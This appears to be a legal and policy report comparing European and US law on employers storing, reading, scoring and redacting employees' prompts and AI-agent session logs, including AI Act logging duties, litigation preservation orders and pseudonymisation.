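Safety monitoring of agents fits the Norwegian exceptions only in part. An agent that picks up a colleague's credential has plausibly caused a security breach. It is unclear whether a Norwegian employer could also read sessions to find errors that are not breaches, such as an agent comparing the wrong month's timesheets. The employer might do better to treat this reading as access to a particular employee's stored material, which the regulation permits where daily operations or another legitimate interest make it necessary. The employer should then, as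 far as possible, notify the employee, hear her views and let her attend with a representative. An employer can follow that procedure for one session, but not for a monitor that reads thousands a day.

### The EU's unfinished law on algorithmic management

A 2002 directive sets the EU's minimum standard for informing and consulting employees, but it applies only to companies above a certain size. It covers decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, and employers may doubt that a log does that. The AI Act adds a duty to inform workers about high-risk systems. Apart from these laws, the EU's most specific rules on monitoring software are in the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that software can satisfy the GDPR and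 still impose unreasonable targets. They cite an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their applications.

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. It asks the Commission for a legislative proposal, but only after an impact assessment and on the basis of its results. This condition explains why press reports disagreed about what Parliament had asked for. Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management* reported a call for legislation, while Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that members had removed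 that call after opposition led by the centre-right.

Under the law outlined in the annex to the resolution, employers would have to tell workers and their representatives which data a monitoring system collects and why. They would also have to consult both groups about systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, working time or the allocation of tasks. This requirement would cover less than Germany's, because an employer could say that its safety logs affect none of those things. Other parts of the annex are stricter. Parliament wants to ban such systems from processing workers' health data and private communications, with few exceptions. Read literally, the ban would make it unlawful to store the sentence about the hospital.

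In March 2026 the Commission promised to respond with a legislative act, but it left the content open and dependent on talks with unions and employers, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists protection from excessive monitoring among the topics of a second consultation, which ran until 28 September. During that consultation the Commission had not yet decided between one directive and several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

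The European Trade Union Confederation, in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, called the Commission's options too weak and demanded binding law. Bitkom had urged Parliament to reject its report. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (7 December 2026) reported that the Commission was due to publish the Quality Jobs Act on 15 December and that unions wanted it reworked. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the Act, so employers cannot plan on its terms yet.

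Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over the design of these systems, because representatives who hear about software shortly before installation can hardly change it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms in a country with strong works councils are a weak basis for generalising, but the result counts against the assumption that consultation only slows things down.

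British employees have weaker legal rights to a say in monitoring. The United Kingdom has no counterpart to co-determination, and in companies with at least 50 employees, staff normally have to request a formal consultation arrangement before they get one. A recognised union can bargain over monitoring, but many office workers have no union. Between July and September 2026, the government consulted on possible changes in *Make Work Pay* (2026), a paper on workplace monitoring technologies that it expressly labelled as not government policy.

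## What protects employees in the United States?

A private employer in the United States may monitor its own systems unless a specific rule forbids it, and many of the rules that exist only require notice. It can therefore usually just start logging agent sessions. A German employer would first need a legal basis under the GDPR and an agreement with its works council, if it has one. In *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, Adem, Mitchell and Pontious trace American employees' privacy rights to a mixture of federal statutes, state law and court decisions, most of which predate AI.

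American dismissal law makes the logs more dangerous for employees. In every state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, so an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not prohibit. BT's call-centre employees won because their managers had treated them unfairly, but an American without a union contract normally could not bring that claim.

### Reading prompts under federal law

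The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts employers in two main ways. Its wiretap provisions forbid intercepting the contents of electronic communications, and appeals courts generally take "intercepting" to mean capturing them in transit. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, forbids unauthorized access to messages that a service provider holds. According to Adem and colleagues, the exceptions for employers are so broad that much AI-driven monitoring escapes meaningful federal regulation.

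An automated monitor that copies each prompt on its way to the AI provider could count as intercepting it. The employer's simplest defence is consent. Federal law requires consent from only one party to a communication, and employers usually get it by having staff accept a monitoring policy. But the consent covers only what the policy describes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer listened to sales calls. A supervisor listened to a call in which a friend asked her about a job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that she had consented to the monitoring of personal calls only as far as needed to establish that they were personal.

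The business exceptions fit agents less well. One lets the provider of a communication service intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its property. An employer that runs its own network might rely on this exception to look for stolen passwords, but could hardly rely on it to grade prompts. The other covers telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. Even if a court extended it to AI software, the employer would still face the rule in *Watkins* that it must stop listening once a call turns out to be personal. A monitor can't skip the personal part of the payroll analyst's prompt in this way, because she mentioned the hospital in the same sentence as her instructions.

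Employers more often read prompts after the agent has finished than while it is running. The Stored Communications Act does little to prevent this if the prompts are on the employer's own servers, because it exempts access authorized by the service's provider. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court applied this exemption to an insurer that had searched a salesman's email on its own system.

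Prompts held by an outside AI provider are a harder case. The closest precedent involves the city of Ontario, California, which asked its pager company for transcripts of a police officer's text messages. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the company had broken the Act by handing them over, because the city paid for the service but was neither the sender nor the recipient. The Supreme Court did not reconsider that ruling in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). It decided only the constitutional question and found the city's review of the messages reasonable.

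An AI provider could distinguish itself from the pager company because it stores and processes data for its business customer, and the Act lets that kind of service disclose content with the subscriber's consent. The provider could also argue that the employer, through its agent, is the recipient of the prompt. It is uncertain whether courts would accept either argument, but the provider doesn't need them if the employee has agreed to the disclosure.

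An employee's personal account is much better protected. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a New York federal court found that an employer had violated the Act by opening a former employee's personal email with a password he had left saved on a work computer. An employer that opened an employee's personal ChatGPT account in the same way could also violate the Act.

The constitutional right in *Quon* protects only government employees from their employers. In the private sector, employees can sue for invasion of privacy, but they usually have to show a highly offensive intrusion. Adem and colleagues describe a California case, *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), in which an employer that hid a camera in an office was not liable. New Jersey's supreme court was more protective in *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), where an employee had emailed her lawyer from a company laptop.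 The employer's policy was ambiguous, and the court held that owning the laptop did not by itself entitle the employer to read the emails. An employee who asked an agent to improve a letter to her lawyer would have a weaker case, because she would have given the letter to her employer's software.

### What New York, Connecticut and Delaware employers must disclose

New York has required private employers to give notice of electronic monitoring since May 2022. They must warn each new employee in writing that phone calls, email and internet use may be monitored "at any and all times and by any lawful means", get a signed or electronic acknowledgement, and post the notice where staff can easily see it. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third.

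Connecticut's 1998 law requires more detail in one respect, since the notice must identify the types of monitoring that may occur. The employer need only post the notice in a conspicuous place, and employees don't have to sign anything. An employer may skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct and expects monitoring to produce evidence. The law defines monitoring as collecting information on the employer's premises, so it may not cover the monitoring of an analyst who starts an agent from home.

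A Delaware employer must describe its monitoring policies or activities to employees, either in a one-time notice that the employee acknowledges or in an electronic notice on each day the employee uses the company's email or internet access. The penalty is $100 per violation.

None of these laws mentions AI, but New York's and Delaware's both cover electronic transmissions and internet use, which include prompts sent to a cloud service. Both exempt processes that manage the volume or type of traffic solely to maintain or protect a computer system, as long as the processes don't target individuals. This exemption covers a spam filter, but probably not a monitor that leads a reviewer to a named employee's session.

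A company can comply with all three laws and still keep every prompt forever. It does not have to justify the monitoring, and an employee would not learn from the New York notice whether her manager reads her prompts or uses them in her appraisal.

### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) comes closest to the GDPR. Its exemption for employee data ended on 1 January 2023, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The act covers mid-size and larger for-profit businesses operating in the state, according to the law firm Littler. These businesses must tell employees what data they collect, why, and how long they will keep it, and they may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose.

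Under the CCPA, an employee can ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected. She can also ask for deletion, but the employer may refuse if it needs the data for security or has to preserve it for a lawsuit. The Act forbids retaliation for any of these requests (Fisher Phillips, 2024). Employees can sue under the Act itself only over certain data breaches. For other violations, they must rely on California's attorney general or privacy agency to enforce it.

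New California regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*. They require a risk assessment for several kinds of processing, two of which matter for agent logs. The first is the processing of sensitive data, such as health information or union membership. The second, described in Squire Patton Boggs' *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing*, is automated processing that uses systematic observation to infer traits such as an employee's ability, reliability, behaviour or performance at work.

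A program that only checks whether an agent exceeded its permissions may avoid the second category. One that scores employees for insider risk, or rates how well they write prompts, falls within it. If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the employer has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. Littler, in *California’s Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, interprets the rules on automated decisions as forbidding an employer to proceed if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits.

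Employees also gain rights to information and, with exceptions, to opt out when technology makes significant decisions about them, such as those on pay, promotion or dismissal. Employers that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The regulator narrowed these rules before adopting them. Under the final version, described in Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025), they apply only to decisions made without human involvement. They don't cover a decision by a manager who understands a monitor's score, considers other evidence and has the authority to disagree, though the employer would still need the risk assessment.

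### The four California laws of 2026

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on automation at work. His announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), promises protection from "AI-powered workplace surveillance", but the laws are narrower than that suggests. Three of them set no starting date, so they take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule, described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, while SB 947 sets its own date.

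| Law | Main requirement | Starts | Does it reach agent logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal based solely on an automated system; human corroboration and notice where the employer relies primarily on one | 1 July 2027 | Not the stored log, but probably scores or flags that managers use against employees |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance tools that infer emotional states or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if AI reads emotions from the prompts |
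| AB 1331 | No surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms, with narrow exceptions | 1 January 2027 | Hardly ever |
| SB 951 | Extra details in mass-layoff notices where AI replaces jobs, including which job functions it will take over | 1 January 2027 | No |

SB 947 matters most for agent logs. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a process that produces simplified output, such as a score or classification, to assist or replace human judgment, and that materially affects people. It excludes databases and other compilations of data. The law therefore doesn't cover a team leader who reads the payroll transcript and disciplines the analyst, but it probably applies if she acts on a monitor's risk score instead.

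When an employer relies primarily on such a score, someone must corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the score, but this is a weak check if she looks only at the passages the monitor selected. If she finds the score incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. A score that counted the analyst's three corrections but missed that she had stopped the agent would probably be incomplete or misleading.

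The employer must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision, and she can request a description of the data about her that the system used. If she shows in a case that the employer used an automated system to discipline her, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

The legislature weakened the bill considerably. Earlier versions would have given workers a copy of the previous 12 months of data and their own right to sue, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements", Brightmine's *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws* reports. The enacted law's human-review rules cover discipline and dismissal but don't define discipline, so an employer could argue that a poor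 appraisal or a smaller bonus falls outside them.

SB 947 also forbids using these systems to infer protected characteristics, or to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls the second ban unique and broadly worded. The first ban could cause a problem for privacy filters, because software has to recognize health remarks to remove them. An employer can reasonably answer that a filter used only for deletion does not help anyone make a decision about the employee.

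AB 1883 defines a surveillance tool broadly enough to include almost any system that records employees' communications, but its bans are much narrower (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). An AI monitor may record that a user corrected the agent three times but may not infer that she was frustrated. Developers who use frustration as a sign that an agent is failing will have to measure corrections or repeated requests instead.

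The law also lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which leaves some doubt about whether they may use emotion recognition for that purpose. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier version that allowed safety tools only if their AI did not infer emotions, and the safer reading is that this limit still applies. The California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) summarizes a May draft that would also have banned tools from inferring that workers were engaged in legally protected activity, but lawmakers removed this ban. AB 1883 therefore does not stop an employer from using AI to label prompts about a union.

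The remaining two laws have little to do with agent logs. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) covers the bathroom rules, and its *SB 951* (2026) covers the additions to layoff notices. Lansing reports that the coalition behind the Berkeley report on workplace monitoring does not expect federal regulation soon.

### When a prompt mentions pay or a union

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Act excludes supervisors, among others. An employer may notice open union activity in the ordinary course of business, but it may not go out of its way to watch organizing or give employees the impression that it is.

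In an October 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, urged the Board to take a stricter approach to electronic monitoring. Under her proposal, the Board would presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could respond that its business need outweighed the harm. Even if that argument succeeded, the employer would normally have to disclose the technology, its reasons for using it and what it did with the information.

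The Board never adopted this test, and acting general counsel William Cowen withdrew the memo in February 2025. The general counsel decides which cases to prosecute, but the Board makes the law through its decisions, so the withdrawal did not change the older ban on spying on organizers.

An employer whose safety monitor reads every session the same way probably does not break that ban just because one prompt mentions a union. A violation is much more likely if the employer adds "union" to the monitor's search terms after hearing about a union campaign, or if a reviewer passes the prompt to the employee's manager. Safety reviewers rarely need sessions to be labeled as union activity. Anthropic's Smart Reports already withhold summaries of sessions they identify as involving union activity, but an employer that builds its own monitor has to add such a limit itself.

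Protection also depends on what the employee was doing. An employee who asks an agent whether she is underpaid may be acting only for herself. If she asks it to draft a message inviting colleagues to discuss pay, she is preparing for group action, and the Board has treated such preparation as protected since *Meyers Industries* (1986). Under *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), employers can generally reserve their computer systems for work, and they would probably try to apply this rule to agents. They still can't enforce it only against union supporters.

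In a retaliation case, an employee usually has to show that her employer knew about the protected activity. A record of who opened her session could help her prove that the employer knew.

### One company in New York and Los Angeles

Suppose an insurance company with offices in both cities stores every prompt its employees give to AI agents for a year. A language model reads each prompt and scores the employee, and team leaders can read the prompts too. The company wants to use the scores in appraisals and, eventually, in dismissals.

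Federal law mainly requires the company to get consent that covers prompts and to avoid monitoring employees' efforts to organize. No general federal rule stops the company from storing the data for a year or a team leader from using the scores in appraisals, although discrimination law still applies.

In New York, the company also gives employees a notice to acknowledge and puts up a poster. If it uses the scores to screen employees for promotion in New York City, it may also need an independent bias audit under the city's 2021 law on automated employment decisions. Apart from these requirements, a manager could dismiss an employee over a low score without having to tell her that the score existed.

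The company has much more to do for its Los Angeles office. It must tell employees why it collects their data and how long it keeps it, answer their requests to see it, and assess the risks of using their prompts to infer how well they work. If the model reads prompts in transit, the company must also consider California's wiretap law, which generally requires the consent of all parties to a communication. From January 2027, the company may not use the model to score anyone's mood. From July, if it dismisses someone mainly because of the model's score, it will need corroborating evidence and will have to give notice.

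Even in Los Angeles, the company could probably keep using the scores in appraisals if its risk assessment supported this and managers exercised real judgment. But an employee there could request her prompts and challenge mistakes in them, while a colleague in New York doing the same job with the same agent might have to sue to see hers.

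## Which laws require agent logs, and do they conflict with privacy law?

A European employer has a stronger case for keeping agent logs if a law requires them, because employees cannot object under Article 21 of the GDPR to processing based on a legal obligation. The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but many agents used at work are not in that class. Rules on finance, cybersecurity and litigation add other duties, and only some of those duties cover what an employee typed.

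### The AI Act's logging rules

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. An employer is normally a deployer. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.

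*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. It is unclear whether an employer controls a log that it could get from its vendor but has never requested.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024), it is not entirely clear whether this is a separate duty or depends on national rules about informing staff. Either way, German works councils keep their stronger rights.

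None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. If a system is on the market before its date, the Act generally applies only once the design changes significantly. Vendors update agents so often that few could rely on this exemption for long.

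### Which agents are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that employers use to decide on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate staff. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this list with examples. They are the best available guide, but they are not binding. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them.

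One example is a law firm whose system scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times, email responsiveness and participation in voluntary activities, then uses the scores to distribute client matters. The Commission considers this system high-risk because the better assignments can shape a career. An agent that did the same would also be high-risk. Splitting the scoring and the assignment of work between two agents would not change this, because the Commission would assess the linked agents as a single system. An agent that considered only associates' availability and required licences would fall outside the high-risk list.

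The software company with 200 developers, by contrast, normally has no duty under the Act to log its coding agents, because they write and change code, which Annex III does not mention. The company therefore can't cite the Act as its reason for keeping every prompt for a year.

General office agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A literal reading could require an employer to keep logs even if its staff use the agent only to compare timesheets. A provider can exclude high-risk uses, but a sentence in its terms of service is not enough if its advertising promotes them.

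### Evaluating employees from their logs

A language model that reads a stored log is part of an AI system, though the log itself is not one. If an employer uses that system to evaluate staff, the use is on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission treats systematic monitoring and systematic evaluation as separate grounds, so either is enough, even if nobody's pay or hours change. Performance includes both the quality and quantity of work. A system that scored the payroll analyst on her prompts would therefore be high-risk, even if her team leader made the final decision.

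The draft excludes systems that an employer uses purely to protect property and company assets. A monitor that catches agents altering payment records should therefore be excluded. If a team leader starts using its flags in appraisals, that change of purpose would bring the monitor under the AI Act, as well as causing problems under the GDPR. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers insider-risk scores, because the Commission lists "employee risk profiling" as an example of monitoring behaviour, while an employer would say it buys such software to protect its assets.

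The draft also excludes some tools that warn only the employee. For example, an agent would not be high-risk just because it warned the analyst, and nobody else, that it was about to change payment records.

Whether a system is high-risk normally depends on the purpose its provider intended. Anthropic's warning against using Smart Reports to evaluate individuals therefore supports an argument that the feature is not high-risk, as long as its marketing is consistent with the warning. An employer that ignores such a warning and uses the product to appraise employees may take on the provider's duties, including those on design and documentation.

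Employers may use high-risk systems if they meet the requirements, although Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, calls this classification a "prohibition". One requirement is to keep logs of the appraisal system, so the employer would hold one set of records about how employees use their agents and another about how it evaluated those employees.

### Duties under the GDPR and sector rules

The GDPR itself gives employers a reason to keep some logs. It requires them to secure personal data and to be able to show that they comply with the law. An employer with no record that an agent opened a salary file would struggle to do either.

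The AEPD recommends tracing the information an agent processed, the sources it accessed and the services it used, including inputs and outputs. This can include prompt text. To limit copies of that text where several activities share a language model, the AEPD advises that the model's own log record only the origin and type of each request. The content can go into a separate log for each activity, under the organization's own rules. These are recommendations, and the GDPR does not specify which fields to log.

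EU cybersecurity law is more specific about which events to log. The detailed rules under DORA, the regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, require logs of events such as access, system changes and network traffic. Rules under the NIS2 directive impose similar duties on cloud providers and some other digital businesses. Neither set of rules sets a single retention period for all logs. A record that the analyst's agent opened the salary file at 22:51 would serve the purposes of these rules, usually without including her prompt.

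Investment firms have a duty that comes closer to requiring full-text logs. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, they must record telephone calls and electronic communications about client orders and certain trades. They must keep these records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. If a trader tells an agent to buy shares for a client, it is uncertain whether her prompt counts as such a communication, because the law predates these agents. A cautious firm would keep it.

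The AI Act requires financial institutions to keep logs from high-risk AI as part of the documentation they already keep under financial law, so they don't need a second archive.

### When a lawsuit stops deletion

A company in a lawsuit may have to keep records it would otherwise delete. In the United States, this duty can begin before anyone sues, once the company should know of a potential claim. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* finds that courts apply the ordinary tests of relevance and reasonableness to AI records. Telling employees not to delete their chats may achieve little, because the tool holds the records and may erase them automatically. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to check whether they need to pause deletion or even turn logging on.

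English court rules also require parties in many civil cases to suspend deletion until the proceedings end, and to take reasonable steps to stop third parties from destroying documents held for them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026), employment tribunals have no equivalent express rule, only an implied duty that follows from orders to disclose documents. An employee who disputes her dismissal would be wise to ask in writing for her session logs before the retention period ends.

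In The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The programmer Simon Willison noted that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying customers' own programs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. The order also excluded programs that used zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing from them to preserve. OpenAI could therefore be keeping chats that employees of a small firm on the Team plan had deleted, while a corporation on the Enterprise plan was unaffected.

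The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve output as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving output from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were.

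The opposing party in a lawsuit does not automatically get to read preserved data. In January 2026, a judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court considered sufficient: the court had reduced the number of logs from tens of billions, the logs were de-identified, and a protective order restricted their use.

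The court treated an employer's own prompts differently, refusing to make The New York Times hand over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool. According to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025), the court found them irrelevant to the main copyright issues and found that checking tens of thousands of entries for confidential legal material would be disproportionate. Employees can't count on the same result in a case about their own work, where the prompts may be the main evidence. The law firm Spencer Fane advises businesses to assume that a court can order them to produce what their employees typed.

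### What the employer actually has to record

| Source of the duty | What it requires | Full prompt text? | Employee's name? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Not expressly | Not expressly for workplace systems | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| GDPR security and accountability | Evidence that the employer protects data and complies | Sometimes, depending on the risk | Often an identifiable account | As long as the purpose requires |
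| DORA and NIS2 rules | Security events, such as access and system changes | Generally no | Usually an account that can be traced | Generally set by the company |
| MiFID II | Communications about client orders and certain trades | Yes, if a prompt counts as one | Usually | Five years, or up to seven |
| Litigation | Existing records relevant to the dispute, and sometimes new ones | If relevant | If relevant | Until the duty ends |

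None of these rules generally requires an employer to keep every prompt under the employee's real name. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 sets no such list for workplace systems, so an employer may be able to comply by logging coded user identifiers, times, tool calls and outcomes, if these are enough to trace the risks of its system.

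*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that high-risk work shared between people and AI requires more than ordinary system logs, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. This is reasonable, since a reviewer often can't judge an agent without knowing its instructions. But a record of who delegated what, and who approved it, doesn't need to include the whole conversation, and the argument covers only high-risk systems.

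### Where minimum and maximum periods collide

Suppose an Italian employer uses a high-risk agent to distribute work and keeps its logs under employees' names. The AI Act will require the employer to keep those logs for at least six months, but the Italian regulator allowed the Region of Lombardy to keep identifiable browsing logs for only 90 days. Under Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, the six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise.

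This exception doesn't settle every case, because the GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The employer can often avoid the problem by deleting the prompt text early and keeping coded event records for the full six months. It has a better argument for keeping names when an employee may want to contest how the agent treated her, since an anonymous log would not help her prove her claim.

The five-year rule for investment firms causes less difficulty in principle, because EU law sets the period and the firm has a legal obligation to keep those communications. But that obligation doesn't cover the trader's other prompts, so the firm needs a way to separate the two.

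In lawsuits, the usual solution is to narrow the duty to preserve data. The GDPR lets an organization refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but this does not justify suspending deletion for everyone. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recommends using systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, and negotiating limits on the period, places and people that the duty covers. If the payroll analyst went to court, her employer could preserve her session and the related payroll records while continuing to delete her colleagues' prompts.

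Foreign court orders are harder to reconcile with the GDPR. Its legal-obligation basis covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so a New York order does not by itself entitle a company to keep European employees' prompts. The company would need another basis, probably legitimate interest, and might be penalized in Europe for obeying the New York court. In the OpenAI case, the parties agreed to exclude European data only after more than four months. The dispute did not affect employers whose vendor stored no prompts, but those employers had to keep any logs they needed themselves.

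## How much can be removed from agent logs while keeping them useful for safety?

An employer can remove much of the data in its agent logs. The GDPR requires it to keep no more than it needs, and most safety investigations concern very few sessions. But nobody knows in advance which sessions will need investigating, and a reviewer who opens one usually needs the employee's exact words. Employers can reduce the data at several points between an employee typing a prompt and somebody reading a report about it, and each method fails in a different way.

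### Choosing what to write down

Employers can prevent misuse of logged text by not storing it. For example, before an agent sends an email for an employee, the company's software might have to check whether the agent may write to people outside the company. A simple design copies the address, subject line and message into the log as evidence. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that the check only requires knowing whether the address is external. The log can record that fact instead of the address.

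This matters most when a company wants a log that nobody can alter without being detected. Each entry in such a log contains a hash of the previous one (a short code computed from its contents), so deleting an entry breaks the chain. Personal details in an entry therefore stay there for years. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* says the usual remedies work badly. If the software blanks out text before writing the entry, an auditor can't tell what it removed, and if it replaces every value with a hash, rules can't match on any of the values.

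The AEPD advises organizations to limit logs to what security requires by dropping metadata that has no use and unlinking a user's actions when nobody needs the connection. It also advises them to minimize data at each step of a task. For example, an agent that answers emails can check a draft's grammar without knowing the recipient's name, and can send the message without analyzing its content.

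The table applies this to the payroll analyst's session.

| Full entry | Fact the employer could keep instead | What a reviewer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the salary file | The agent read a file classed as pay data | Whose salaries the agent saw |
| Text of the tool result | Number of records returned | Whether the file contained hidden instructions that misled the agent |
| Time of each message | Order of the messages, and whether she replied within two minutes | Whether somebody used her account at an unusual hour |
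| First prompt | Type of task, and whether she allowed changes to records | Whether her permission covered the salary file |

The employer has to choose which of these facts to keep before it knows what will go wrong, and the choice about the last row has the most serious consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorized the recipient. The paper calls for limits on what logs may be used for, access by role, retention rules and a way to extract the minimum evidence for a dispute. It does not conclude that employers should keep everything, because detailed logs expose workers' actions to people who have no need to see them.

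The AEPD advises tracing an agent's inputs and outputs, which favours fuller logs, and its guidance also recommends controls on employees who use agents, to prevent abuse. An employer could cite the guidance to support either a minimal or a detailed log, so it has to decide based on the risk each agent poses. Storing prompts for a while is justified for an agent that can change payment records, but probably not for one that only formats slides.

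### Redacting personal details

If the employer does store text, software can replace names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) recommends doing this before the prompt reaches the model, because otherwise the details also end up with the AI provider, in the application's logs and often on a platform that stores prompts for debugging. That works for many tasks, but the payroll agent needs colleagues' names to match overtime with timesheets. In her case, the employer could redact only the logged copy.

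The paper compares four designs. The simplest looks for fixed patterns, such as the shape of an email address. Microsoft Presidio uses a language-processing model, so it can find names that aren't on any list, but it needs more computing time. The other two combine these approaches. The paper also counts business terms that the software removes by mistake. These errors matter for safety because a filter that confuses a server's name with a person's would hide which system the agent changed.

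Even the best redaction systems make many errors. *RedactionBench* (2026) tested redaction on 200 documents, and the best performers, frontier models with access to tools, averaged 0.71. The score is based on two standard measures of overlap that equal 1 for a perfect match. Measures of this kind also penalize a system for masking too much, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 29% of private details were left unmasked.

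The hardest details to filter out are those that reveal something private only in context. A filter can learn to remove the word "hospital", but if the analyst had written that she couldn't eat after midnight, the filter might have left that in, and her colleagues would have understood that she was having a medical procedure.

Redaction does little damage to some kinds of investigation. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which of several cooperating agents produced each part of a text. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers barely changed the method's accuracy, apart from a small drop in two of the nine arrangements. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) rewrote agents' records to hide trade know-how, such as formulas and thresholds, and the rewritten records still contained the evidence an auditor needed. Other people's software could recover much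 of the know-how from the original records, but it did worse with the rewritten ones than with no records at all.

Neither test measured whether a reviewer could still tell that an agent had gone beyond its user's request. Rewriting the logs could make this harder to judge. A tool could turn the analyst's sentence into "the user needed the work tonight and allowed the necessary steps", which removes the reference to the hospital but also replaces her wording with the tool's interpretation. Lim and Neo have good reason to make their automated judge quote permissive phrases word for word.

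### Replacing names with codes

Pseudonymisation, which the AEPD recommends for log entries, hides who wrote the text as long as the reviewers can't access the key. The AEPD also suggests giving the agent one-time tokens to use with other components or outside services, so that those components and services can't build a profile of the employee.

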